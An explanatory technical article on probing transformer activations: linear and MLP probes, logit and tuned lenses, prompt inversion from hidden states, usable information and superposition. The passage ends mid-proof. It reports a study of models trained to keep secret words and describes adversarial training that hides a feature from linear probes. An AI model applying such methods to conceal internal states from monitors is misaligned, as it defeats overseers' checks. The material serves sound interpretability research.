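# Linear and Nonlinear Probes of Transformer Residual Streams: What a Larger Probe Recovers and What It Shows

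## What linear and MLP probes measure

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on the internal activations of a frozen neural network to predict a property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the position of a piece on a game board. If the probe predicts the property well on examples outside its training set, the activations carry enough information for a function of that kind to recover it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

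Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe is a simple neural network with at least one hidden layer. It can fit a much wider range of functions and often scores higher. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the higher score, because a more flexible probe can extract more information from the activations but can also do more of the computation itself.

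### The residual stream

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, several thousand numbers long in a large model. Every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. For layer k, with the stream written as h, the update is

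hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h′ₖ is the stream after the attention step. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The MLP block (part of the transformer, and not to be confused with an MLP probe) transforms each token's stream separately. After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix U with one row per vocabulary token, which yields a score for every possible next token.

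*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector, which stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has no preferred coordinates, because rotating it and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would give the same model. A fact may therefore lie along any direction, spread over thousands of coordinates, so a probe takes the whole vector as its input.

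Facts in the residual stream need not be readable by weighted sums. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that the stream at a late layer is a sum of everything earlier layers wrote, but each of those contributions depends nonlinearly on the ones before it. Adding a vector at one layer changes all later contributions in ways that no simple formula predicts. Finding out whether a given fact is linearly readable requires training a linear probe and testing it.

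### Training and testing a probe

The recipe is short. Researchers run the model on labelled inputs, save the stream at a chosen layer and token, fit the probe to the saved vectors, and score it on vectors they held back. In the notation of Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models, with the constant terms renamed c, a linear probe is

ŷ = Wh + c

and an MLP probe with one hidden layer is

ŷ = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + c₁) + c₂

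ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the MLP probe would be equivalent to a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, both formulas produce a single score, which logistic regression (the usual way to fit a linear classifier) turns into a probability.

MLP probes are much larger than linear probes. LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model, has a residual stream of 5,120 numbers, so a linear yes-or-no probe on it has 5,121 parameters, while an MLP probe with 512 hidden units has about 2.6 million. Even a linear probe can fit random labels, because for any labeling of 2,400 training vectors in general position in 5,120 dimensions, some weighted sum separates them perfectly. Training accuracy is therefore not evidence, and probes have to be judged by their held-out accuracy. Careful studies also retrain the same probe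 on random labels, a check known as a control task.

A good held-out score doesn't show that the model uses the fact. Bau Lab give the example of an imagined probe that reads the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, though the model probably has no use for that number. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes representation formation, in which the activations come to carry the fact in readable form, from representation use, in which later computation depends on it. A probe provides evidence only of formation, and evidence of use requires changing the activations and observing the output.

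### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Some linear readouts come from the model itself and need no labels. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(hₖ) = U · Norm(hₖ)

This gives a ranking of next tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer k. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, where the rankings converge fairly steadily on the final answer. It works poorly on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the top-ranked token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. Part of the problem is that the stream's statistics change from layer to layer, and the output matrix fits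 only the last one.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a trained correction for each layer:

TunedLensₖ(hₖ) = U · Norm(Aₖhₖ + cₖ)

Belrose and colleagues fit the matrix Aₖ and the vector cₖ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions) between the resulting distribution over tokens and the model's own final distribution. They used the model's output as the target, rather than human labels, so that training would not reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned.

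Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final next-token predictions, its failure to find information is weak evidence that the stream lacks it. Suppose the stream at some token encodes that the speaker is lying, but this doesn't affect the next word. The lens's training doesn't reward preserving that information, whereas a linear probe trained on labels for lying can still detect it. The logit lens is even more restricted because it tests only one fixed direction per token, the matching row of U. If the model stores "moon" at layer 18 along a direction orthogonal to that row, the lens score for "moon" barely changes, while a probe with a learned direction may read the concept without error.

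In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hold one of five secret words without disclosing it. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly under every kind of prompt. A version of the logit lens, applied to the average difference between the trained copy and the original model, ranked the word high when the model was giving hints, but in some settings with refusals or unrelated prompts it did little better than a baseline with shuffled labels. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge that the probes may have identified the copy rather than the word, because activations from the same trained copies appeared in both the training and test sets.

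A similar caution applies to images. *LatentLens* (2026) tested readouts on the visual tokens of language models that process both images and text. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by at most 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens and did worse on three of four model pairs, but the paper's own readout beat both by a wide margin.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of a trained MLP correction minus that of the logit lens, and takes a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. But the MLP is both trained and nonlinear, while the lens is neither, so a trained linear map might have closed the gap by itself. Isolating the effect of nonlinearity requires comparing an MLP probe with a linear probe trained on the same activations. The difference between their held-out scores is the nonlinear gain.

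### A worked example: the product of two features

The smallest case in which a linear probe fails and an MLP probe succeeds has four points. Suppose a model's activations contain two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 and each on its own axis. For example, a might indicate whether a statement is negated, and b whether its speaker is Alice. The probe must predict the product ab, which is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ. This is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), up to relabeling the values.

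| a | b | Target ab | ReLU(a+b) | ReLU(−a−b) | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

No linear probe classifies all four points correctly. A linear probe's score has the form s = w₁a + w₂b + c. The scores at the two points where the features agree add up to 2c, because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores at the two points where the features differ. A perfect probe would need the first total to be positive and the second negative.

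A linear probe can classify three of the four combinations correctly. The score a + b − 1 is positive only at (+1, +1), so its only error is at (−1, −1). Logistic regression does not produce this line, however, because it penalises confident errors heavily, and the score at (−1, −1) is −3 when it should be positive. The average loss is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for a probe that assigns every point a probability of one half. When the four combinations are equally common, zero weights are the unique optimum. The best line therefore scores 75%, while logistic regression, the standard way to fit a line, scores 50%. The nonlinear gain is 25 or 50 points, depending on which baseline is used.

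An MLP probe with two hidden units computes the target exactly:

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 = ab

The first unit responds when both features are +1 and the second when both are −1. The table shows the arithmetic.

The model in this set-up didn't need to multiply a by b. It stored them as two features, and the MLP probe's hidden layer computed the product. A researcher who saw only the scores, 50% for the linear probe and 100% for the MLP probe, might report that the model represents the product nonlinearly. But the scores would be the same whether the model represented the product or the probe computed it from the two features.

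If the model had computed the product of a and b and written it along a third axis, the activations would be (a, b, ab) and a linear probe could read the product directly. Models do this more often than one might expect. In a 2024 post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks prefixed statements about cities with "Alice:" or "Bob:", negated half of them, and trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. In every case he examined, the probes recovered the XOR of two features perfectly or almost perfectly, even when the XOR had no obvious use. A commenter who tried a similar experiment on another model got over 90% on the single features and at most 75% on their XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% on the XOR when only a and b are present, so the commenter's XOR result may not be evidence that the model computed it.

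A product can also be linearly present but weak. If the third axis carries only 0.1 times ab, the probe needs a weight of 10 on it, and the penalty routinely added to prevent overfitting discourages large weights. *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds this pattern in a toy network, where reading out a single feature takes weights of at most 4 and reading out an XOR takes weights of up to about 13. A linear probe may therefore fail because of its regularisation setting.

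### Reading the scores

When a trained linear probe fails and an MLP probe succeeds, at least three different states of affairs could lie behind it.

The model may encode the fact nonlinearly. For example, it could store a quantity as the activations' distance from a central point, regardless of direction. No weighted sum of the activations recovers that distance, but a small MLP does so easily. Lee and colleagues cite a finding of this type in recurrent networks, an older architecture, which stored a token's position in concentric, onion-like layers.

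Or the probe may compute the fact from ingredients that the model represents separately, as with ab. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in networks trained on atoms rather than text. The paper removed from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from chemical composition, then tested whether probes could still predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. A linear probe explained none of the variance in mass. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained between 68% and 95% of it, because the activations still contained information that depended nonlinearly on composition, from which the trees could reconstruct the mass.

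The remaining possibility is a shortcut in the labels. Suppose the positive examples are all very short or very long, and the negative ones are of middling length. An MLP probe can learn the two cut-offs and score well even if the activations contain no trace of the intended property, while a linear probe, which can apply only one cut-off, stays near chance. The MLP probe's large gain would then come from detecting sentence length. Held-out data from the same source would share the flaw, so only a test set built differently would expose it.

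Failure by both probes is also ambiguous, because the fact may be absent or the probes may have missed it. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of ways to combine a text's token activations into one vector, reports that linear and MLP probes both score near chance on some concepts, mostly syntactic ones, in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. The paper concludes that these concepts are not merely difficult for linear probes. That is reasonable for the MLP probes and combined vectors it used, but a combined vector can lose details of word order that the separate token vectors still hold.

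The fact may also be present in the activations when these probes can't learn it from this amount of data. If the example is extended from two features to twenty, with the product of all twenty as the target, a modest MLP could still express the target as a function of the activations. But there are over a million combinations of signs, and a probe trained on a few thousand of them will very probably learn nothing that generalises. Bau Lab describe a symptom of hidden information in which the probe scores at chance, yet transplanting the activations from one input to another transfers the property to the model's output.

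### Why researchers usually start with linear probes

The preference for linear probes is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If it holds for a feature, projecting the activations onto the feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding the direction to the activations strengthens it. The weak form of the hypothesis is that only some of the features a network uses are represented this way. The strong form is that all of them are, which would make the activations approximately a weighted sum of feature directions.

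The strong form is probably false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A linear classifier can still pick out each day, because a line can separate any one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle from the other six. The weak form is hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a feature that doesn't fit was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis only for a fixed model, layer, feature and dataset, so that it can be tested case by case. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

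A more practical reason is that a linear probe's success is easier to interpret. A linear probe cannot multiply a by b, so if it reads the product, the product was computed before the probe. This is a matter of degree, since a linear probe can still add up many weak cues, none of which is the property itself. Slides from Stanford (2026) add that the next layer of the model can use a linearly accessible feature. That is true, but it does not favour linear probes over small MLP probes, because the next layer can use some nonlinearly encoded features too. The transformer's own MLP block has the same form as an MLP probe, a matrix followed by a nonlinearity and another matrix, and could compute ab from a and b in one step with two of its thousands of hidden units.

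Lee and Kondor (2026) argue in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that a reasonable family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates, because two models with identical outputs can differ in their final-layer activations by an invertible linear map plus a shift. They prove that if the family must also be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, it can only be the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case, and the product ab has degree two. On a task about agreement between tokens, a degree-two probe built around a single product of two weighted sums beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points across sizes of the Pythia language models. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, here multiplied by 100.) The theorem is not an argument against MLP probes, because their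 functions at a fixed width do not form a linear space. A degree-two probe like the one above is a middle option that can represent products but has much less capacity than a wide MLP.

Much applied work covers the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe in a paragraph in an appendix. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) makes the typical argument that a nonlinear probe might solve the task by itself, but unlike many papers, it also tries one. Accuracy went up, while the ranking of the models and the rise and fall across layers stayed the same. This is reassuring if the question is where in a network some information peaks, but it doesn't explain the additional accuracy.

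## Recovering the whole prompt from hidden states

When a linear probe and an MLP probe both fail to find a fact that the input text settles by itself, a theorem still makes it very unlikely that the activations lack it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current language models, almost surely give different prompts different hidden states, where a hidden state is the residual stream at one token and layer. If the map from prompts to hidden states is injective, meaning that no two prompts share a hidden state, a hidden state identifies its prompt, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover the prompt from it.

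### The injectivity theorem

The result is surprising because parts of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation removes a vector's scale, for example, and attention averages over many tokens. But the theorem concerns only the vectors that actual prompts produce. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, and a space with thousands of continuous dimensions has ample room for each prompt to have a different vector.

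The theorem assumes that every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax, the GELU activation and the usual forms of normalisation qualify. ReLU does not, because of its kink at zero. The initial weights must come from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

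s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

where r(s; θ) is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, and θ stands for the trained weights.

For any two fixed prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. (A curve on a sheet of paper is such a set, since a point thrown at random has no chance of landing on it.) A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different hidden states rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the rest of the network, which leaves only that token's embedding plus its position. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatched token to the end. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights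 that make any pair collide still form a set of measure zero. A gradient step can stretch and bend a region of weight space but almost never flattens it to zero volume, so training doesn't push the weights into the collision set.

The proof covers untrained networks too, because random weights already separate all prompts. Injectivity is therefore not something a model learns.

Real models depart from the assumptions in several ways. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extended the analysis to every layer and noted that it does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both common in practice. The theorem also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Llama-3.1-8B keeps 4,096 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, they can take at most 2^65,536 combinations of values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more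 possible prompts than that once prompts exceed roughly 3,900 tokens. Whatever the weights, some long prompts must therefore share a last-token state.

Collisions nevertheless seem very rare in ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions, counting any distance below one millionth as a collision. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. For the small model Gemma-3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to 4 bits didn't produce any either. When the activations were rounded instead, von Strauss saw no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper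 layers.

### Reconstructing the text

Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts in practice with an algorithm called SIPIT, which relies on the state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that position. SIPIT starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts of that length. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. It recovered every token of 100 such prompts in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 10-token prompts perfectly after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

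Unlike a probe, SIPIT can run the model. It also has the states of every position at the chosen layer, whereas a probe usually gets a single vector. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough to recover the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on GPT-2 Small, also using the states of every position. Their method adjusts a continuous stand-in for the unknown token by gradient descent until the model's output matches the observed state, then tests the nearest real tokens in order. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps per token and a window of 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider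 window, but in a separate sweep the method reached about 84% with 2,000 steps and the smaller window, so the extra steps probably account for much of the gain.

The failures were mostly common words such as "the" and "of". Their embeddings are so close together that a tiny error in the stand-in picks out the wrong word, and one wrong token disrupts the recovery of all later ones. SIPIT recovered all of the first 100 prompts, while the gradient method's best setting reached 96% on them, so the hidden states did contain the missing 4% and the gradient method failed to find it.

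Recovery from a single vector is much less complete. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small MLP to translate one last-token state into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. The method recovered roughly half of the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. The word-overlap score fell from about 0.60 on 8-token passages to 0.36 on 64-token ones, though the method recovered the general topic better than the wording. Results improved steadily as the training set grew from 10,000 to 640,000 passages.

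Some of the recovered words may be good guesses by the second language model. Zhao and colleagues retrained the system on states paired with unrelated texts, and performance collapsed, which shows that the system needs information from the state to do well. But this control doesn't measure how many words a fluent model could fill in from the topic alone.

### What "not decodable" can mean

If the hidden state identifies the prompt, it also fixes every property that the prompt determines. Some function takes the state back to the prompt and then computes the property. This holds for the prompt's topic and the number of vowels in it, and even for the product of twenty features, which a modest probe could not learn. It holds equally in a network with random weights. The statement "no decoder recovers this property" is then false if it means every possible decoder. It can be true only of decoders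 of a given kind, working at a given numerical precision and trained on a given amount of data. (Sutter and colleagues also assume injectivity in a 2025 theorem on unrestricted alignment maps, which match a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm.)

Other facts, such as the age of the person who typed the prompt or the outcome of a coin toss it doesn't mention, are not functions of the prompt. A probe may beat chance on age, because wording correlates with age, but no decoder can do better from the hidden state than the best possible guess from the text. Token position also limits what a probe can recover. In a decoder-only model, the state at the fifth token determines only the first five tokens, so a probe there can at best predict the later ones.

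A property can also be determined by the prompt without the model representing it in any useful sense. The truth of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is fixed once the sentence is fixed. Some decoder could therefore read it from an untrained network by recovering the sentence and looking up the answer in an encyclopedia, but all of the knowledge would come from the decoder.

### The case for the strongest probe

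Information theory states the same point in terms of quantities. Let S be the text, R the hidden states computed from it, and T the property of interest. The mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

is the number of bits by which observing R reduces uncertainty about T, where H stands for entropy. The data-processing inequality says that no function c can increase it:

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

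Because the model computes R from S, R can't contain more information about T than the text does. One token's state can gain information from other tokens through attention, but the complete set of states at a layer can only keep or lose what the text contained. If the map from S to R is injective, I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used this framework to argue against the preference for simple probes. A probe q assigns probabilities to the values of T, and its expected loss on new data, the cross-entropy H_q(T | R), is never smaller than H(T | R). Hence

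I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Each probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest one, so restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in terms of information, learning the task is no different from finding what the representation encodes. This is their reply to the worry that a powerful probe learns the task itself.

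The argument is correct if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but injectivity makes that goal much less interesting. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, an older language model, gives every word in every sentence a unique vector. (BERT is not decoder-only, so the 2025 theorem doesn't cover it.) They showed that, under this assumption, BERT's states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much sentences reveal about syntax, which is a fact about language rather than about BERT. They accepted this and recommended that researchers find a way to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, but they did not attempt to do so themselves.

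Their experiments also show how far the strongest available probe can fall short of a perfect one. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep MLPs and kept the best. In six of eleven languages, BERT's states appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT's states must actually contain at least as much, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. The probes had extracted a smaller share of the information from BERT.

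### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a definition that includes the decoder. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The remaining uncertainty about Y, given X, is the lowest expected loss that the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(y | x)]

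Here f(y | x) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the predictors don't receive X. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary (Shannon) mutual information. If V is restricted, processing the data can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues use the example of encrypted messages, which contain all the information in the originals but are useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting them makes the content usable without adding Shannon information.

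The earlier example of the product ab, where all four combinations of a and b are equally common, shows the same effect inside a network. Suppose the stream holds only a and b at first, and later layers write ab along a third axis, weakly and then at full strength. The linear probes in the table are logistic regressions with no weight larger than 10. The MLP probes have two hidden units and no limit on their weights.

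| Stream | Shannon information about ab | V-information, linear probes | V-information, MLP probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, b, 0.1ab) | 1 bit | 0.55 bits | 1 bit |
| (a, b, ab) | 1 bit | 1.00 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, the best linear probe again assigns every case a probability of one half, so its loss is one bit and it extracts no usable information. In the second row, a weight of 10 on the third axis gives a score of exactly ab. The loss is log₂(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.45 bits, which leaves 0.55 bits of usable information. The Shannon column never changes, because a and b determined the product from the start. Usable information can also fall if a later layer cancels the third axis.

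*Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, points out that such growth makes existing information more usable but does not create new information. It also warns that training a neural network may not find the best predictor in its family, so measured values are only estimates. Xu and colleagues bound the error from a limited sample. Their bound shrinks with more examples and is looser for richer families, which is one reason a large probe needs more data than a small one.

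V-information measures how easily information can be extracted, and the nonlinear gain can be written as its value for MLP probes minus its value for linear probes. But the definition doesn't specify which probe family V to use. If the question is what the model's next layer could use, V should resemble the functions that layer can compute.

### Storing more features than a linear probe can read

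Linear probes can also fail on features that the model stores linearly. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The feature directions then overlap, so a readout of one feature includes interference from the others.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrates the problem with two features in one dimension. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are never negative, are rarely active, and are stored together as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) returns f₁ and ReLU(−h) returns f₂, except when both are active at once. The rarer the features are, the closer this decoder comes to explaining all of the variance in each. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, the best linear decoder explains only half.

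Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how the gap grows with scale. They assume that at most k of m features are active on any input, and that a layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. They ask how many dimensions d the layer needs for a decoder to read every feature accurately on every such input.

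- For nonlinear decoders, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough, by a classical result from compressed sensing.
- For linear decoders, a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary, and order k² log m is enough.

Both requirements grow only logarithmically with m, so even a linear decoder can read a number of features exponential in the layer's width. But apart from logarithmic factors, ten times as many simultaneously active features require ten times the width for nonlinear decoding and a hundred times for linear decoding. A linear readout adds up the interference from all k active features, so each may contribute only about 1/k of the allowed error, and keeping interference that small takes a width of order k². The nonlinear decoder avoids this by searching for the smallest set of feature values that would produce the observed activations.

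A model may therefore store a feature along a single direction in a layer that holds too many features for a linear probe to read it. The bounds describe the worst case. On natural text, a probe for one feature may meet much less interference, so a linear probe could work well even in a layer narrower than the bound requires. Garg and colleagues also prove that the direction a probe needs can be nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the model stores the feature, so the weights of a successful linear probe don't necessarily show how the model represents the feature.

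An MLP probe may not be able to exploit the gap either. The compressed-sensing decoder uses the directions of all m features and solves an optimisation problem for each input, while an MLP probe usually learns from labels for one feature. Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and a single ReLU to a linear readout doesn't substantially reduce the required width when the features are binary. This is consistent with the two-feature example, because the ReLU decoder there may make mistakes when both features are active. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer networks, the simplest MLP probes, as an open problem.

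## A feature that linear probes read at chance and an MLP probe reads almost perfectly

In 2026 BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, released a small neural network and offered prizes for explaining it. The network predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, names a country or contains a question. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, one of the network's layers represents seven of the features linearly and the eighth in some other way. Contestants had to find the eighth feature, describe its geometry, and train a network with an even stranger representation.

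The puzzle is a useful test of probes because the right answer is known. The layers after the probed one receive only its 64 numbers as input, and they predict every feature with more than 95% accuracy. Those numbers must therefore contain all eight features, even if a probe fails to recover one.

The probed layer is a hidden layer of an MLP, after its ReLU, rather than a transformer residual stream. BlueDot added this five-layer MLP on top of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a frozen sentence encoder that is itself a transformer and whose averaged output is a vector of 384 numbers. The puzzle can show what a neural network is able to do, but it provides little evidence about what language models usually do.

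### Diagnosing the code

One contestant trained a linear probe and an MLP probe on each feature and compared their AUROCs, given here on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance. Seven features scored at least 0.995 with both probes. "Country" scored 0.487 with the linear probe and 0.987 with the MLP probe, a nonlinear gain of 0.5. A researcher with only the linear probe would have wrongly reported that the layer contains no information about countries.

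The contestant then tested the simplest explanation of the gap, that the MLP probe was computing "country" from other features, as with the product ab. They compared the country labels with the AND, OR and XOR of every pair of the other seven features, 63 combinations in all. The best one agreed with the labels on 51.2% of examples, so "country" was not a simple combination of two other features.

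In a plot of the activations, texts mentioning a country appeared to lie nearer the centre of the cloud. Assigning each activation to the class with the nearer average was right only 49.5% of the time. Classifying by the length of the activation vector, with shorter vectors counted as "country", worked better but still imperfectly, with an AUC of 0.79. Distance from the centre seemed to matter, but more in some directions than in others.

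A quadratic probe can capture that kind of pattern. Its score is

s(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + b

where A is a symmetric matrix. Fitting it amounts to running logistic regression on the coordinates of x together with all their squares and pairwise products. With 64 coordinates there would be 2,080 squares and products, so the contestant first reduced the activations to their eight directions of greatest variance, which leaves 36. The AUC rose to 0.973.

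The advantage over an MLP probe is that the fitted matrix can be read. Diagonalising A splits the quadratic part into separate axes:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + … + λ₈(q₈ᵀx)²

The eigenvectors q are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λ is the weight on the squared projection along one of them. If all the eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid. If the signs are mixed, it is a saddle or a hyperboloid. If one eigenvalue is much larger in magnitude than the rest, the boundary is close to a pair of parallel planes, with one class between them and the other outside.

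In the puzzle, the largest eigenvalue by magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. The negative sign means that the "country" score falls as an activation moves away from zero along that axis, in either direction. A large eigenvalue can have little effect on the score if the activations vary much less along its axis than along others, so the contestant tested the axis by itself. The squared projection onto it gave an AUC of 0.944.

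The axis was close to the network's direction for "food". Its cosine similarity with the linear probe's food direction was 0.87, and no other feature exceeded 0.4. The squared projection on the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the whole quadratic probe. A correlation between the two features in the data does not explain this, because the 1,500 examples were split almost evenly among the four combinations of food and country.

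Four invented activations show how one axis can hold two independent features. Let p be the projection on the food direction.

| Text mentions | p | p² |
|---|---|---|
| Food, no country | +3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| A country, no food | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The sign of p gives "food", and p² below 4 gives "country". A linear probe on p can only rank the texts by increasing or decreasing p, and either ranking puts a country text above a non-country text in exactly half of the pairs, so its AUC for "country" is 0.5. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to read "country", because ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) = |p|, which is below 2 exactly when p² is below 4.

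### What the network does with it

The single axis is an approximation. Another contestant trained nonlinear probes that first reduced the activations to a few dimensions. These probes reached 94.7% accuracy on "country" with one dimension and 97.3% with two. In two dimensions, country texts cluster at the centre, surrounded by the other texts, and the direction from the centre encodes "food" and "sentiment".

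To test whether the network uses this structure, the contestant moved activations within the plane and left the other 62 dimensions unchanged. Moving non-country texts towards the centre flipped the network's country prediction 82.1% of the time, and moving country texts outwards flipped it 99.2% of the time. Predictions of the other features changed in about 1% of cases. The network therefore uses the information that the MLP probe found.

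The linear code for "country" disappears at the probed layer and returns at the next. In one contestant's tests, linear probes reached 99% accuracy one layer earlier, 43% at the probed layer and 96% one layer later. Just before the probed layer's ReLU, a linear probe still reads "country" well, almost entirely from 53 units that are negative for nearly every text. The ReLU sets those units to zero and leaves the bullseye. The next layer turns distance from the centre back into a linear signal, using units that each respond on one side of a line across the plane. Running a linear probe at every layer would therefore have revealed the feature, though not how the network carries it through the probed layer.

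### Training against a linear adversary

The puzzle's third task produced networks designed to hide a feature from linear probes. One contestant trained a new network alongside an adversary, a linear classifier trained to predict "country" from two coordinates of a hidden layer. A gradient reversal layer between them passed activations forward unchanged but flipped the sign of the adversary's gradient on the way back. Each update therefore trained the adversary to predict "country" better and the network's earlier layers to make that prediction harder. The network itself still had to output the right answer.

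After training, a linear probe on "country" had an AUC of 0.519 and an MLP probe had an AUC of 0.974, while the network's country predictions were 94.9% accurate. The country texts had split into two clusters, with the other texts in a band between them. The training objective did not specify this arrangement. The adversary had removed the linear code but not the information, because the main task still required it.

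### What a guarantee against linear probes promises

Linear concept erasure has the same aim as the adversary, but it edits the activations of a trained network. Researchers use it to keep classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender, and to test whether a model depends on a property by removing that property. If erasure succeeds, the activations "linearly guard" the property, meaning that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds if and only if every class has the same average activation.

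One direction of the proof takes a single line. Write μ_z for the average activation of class z and μ for the overall average. For any convex loss L and any linear score wᵀx + c,

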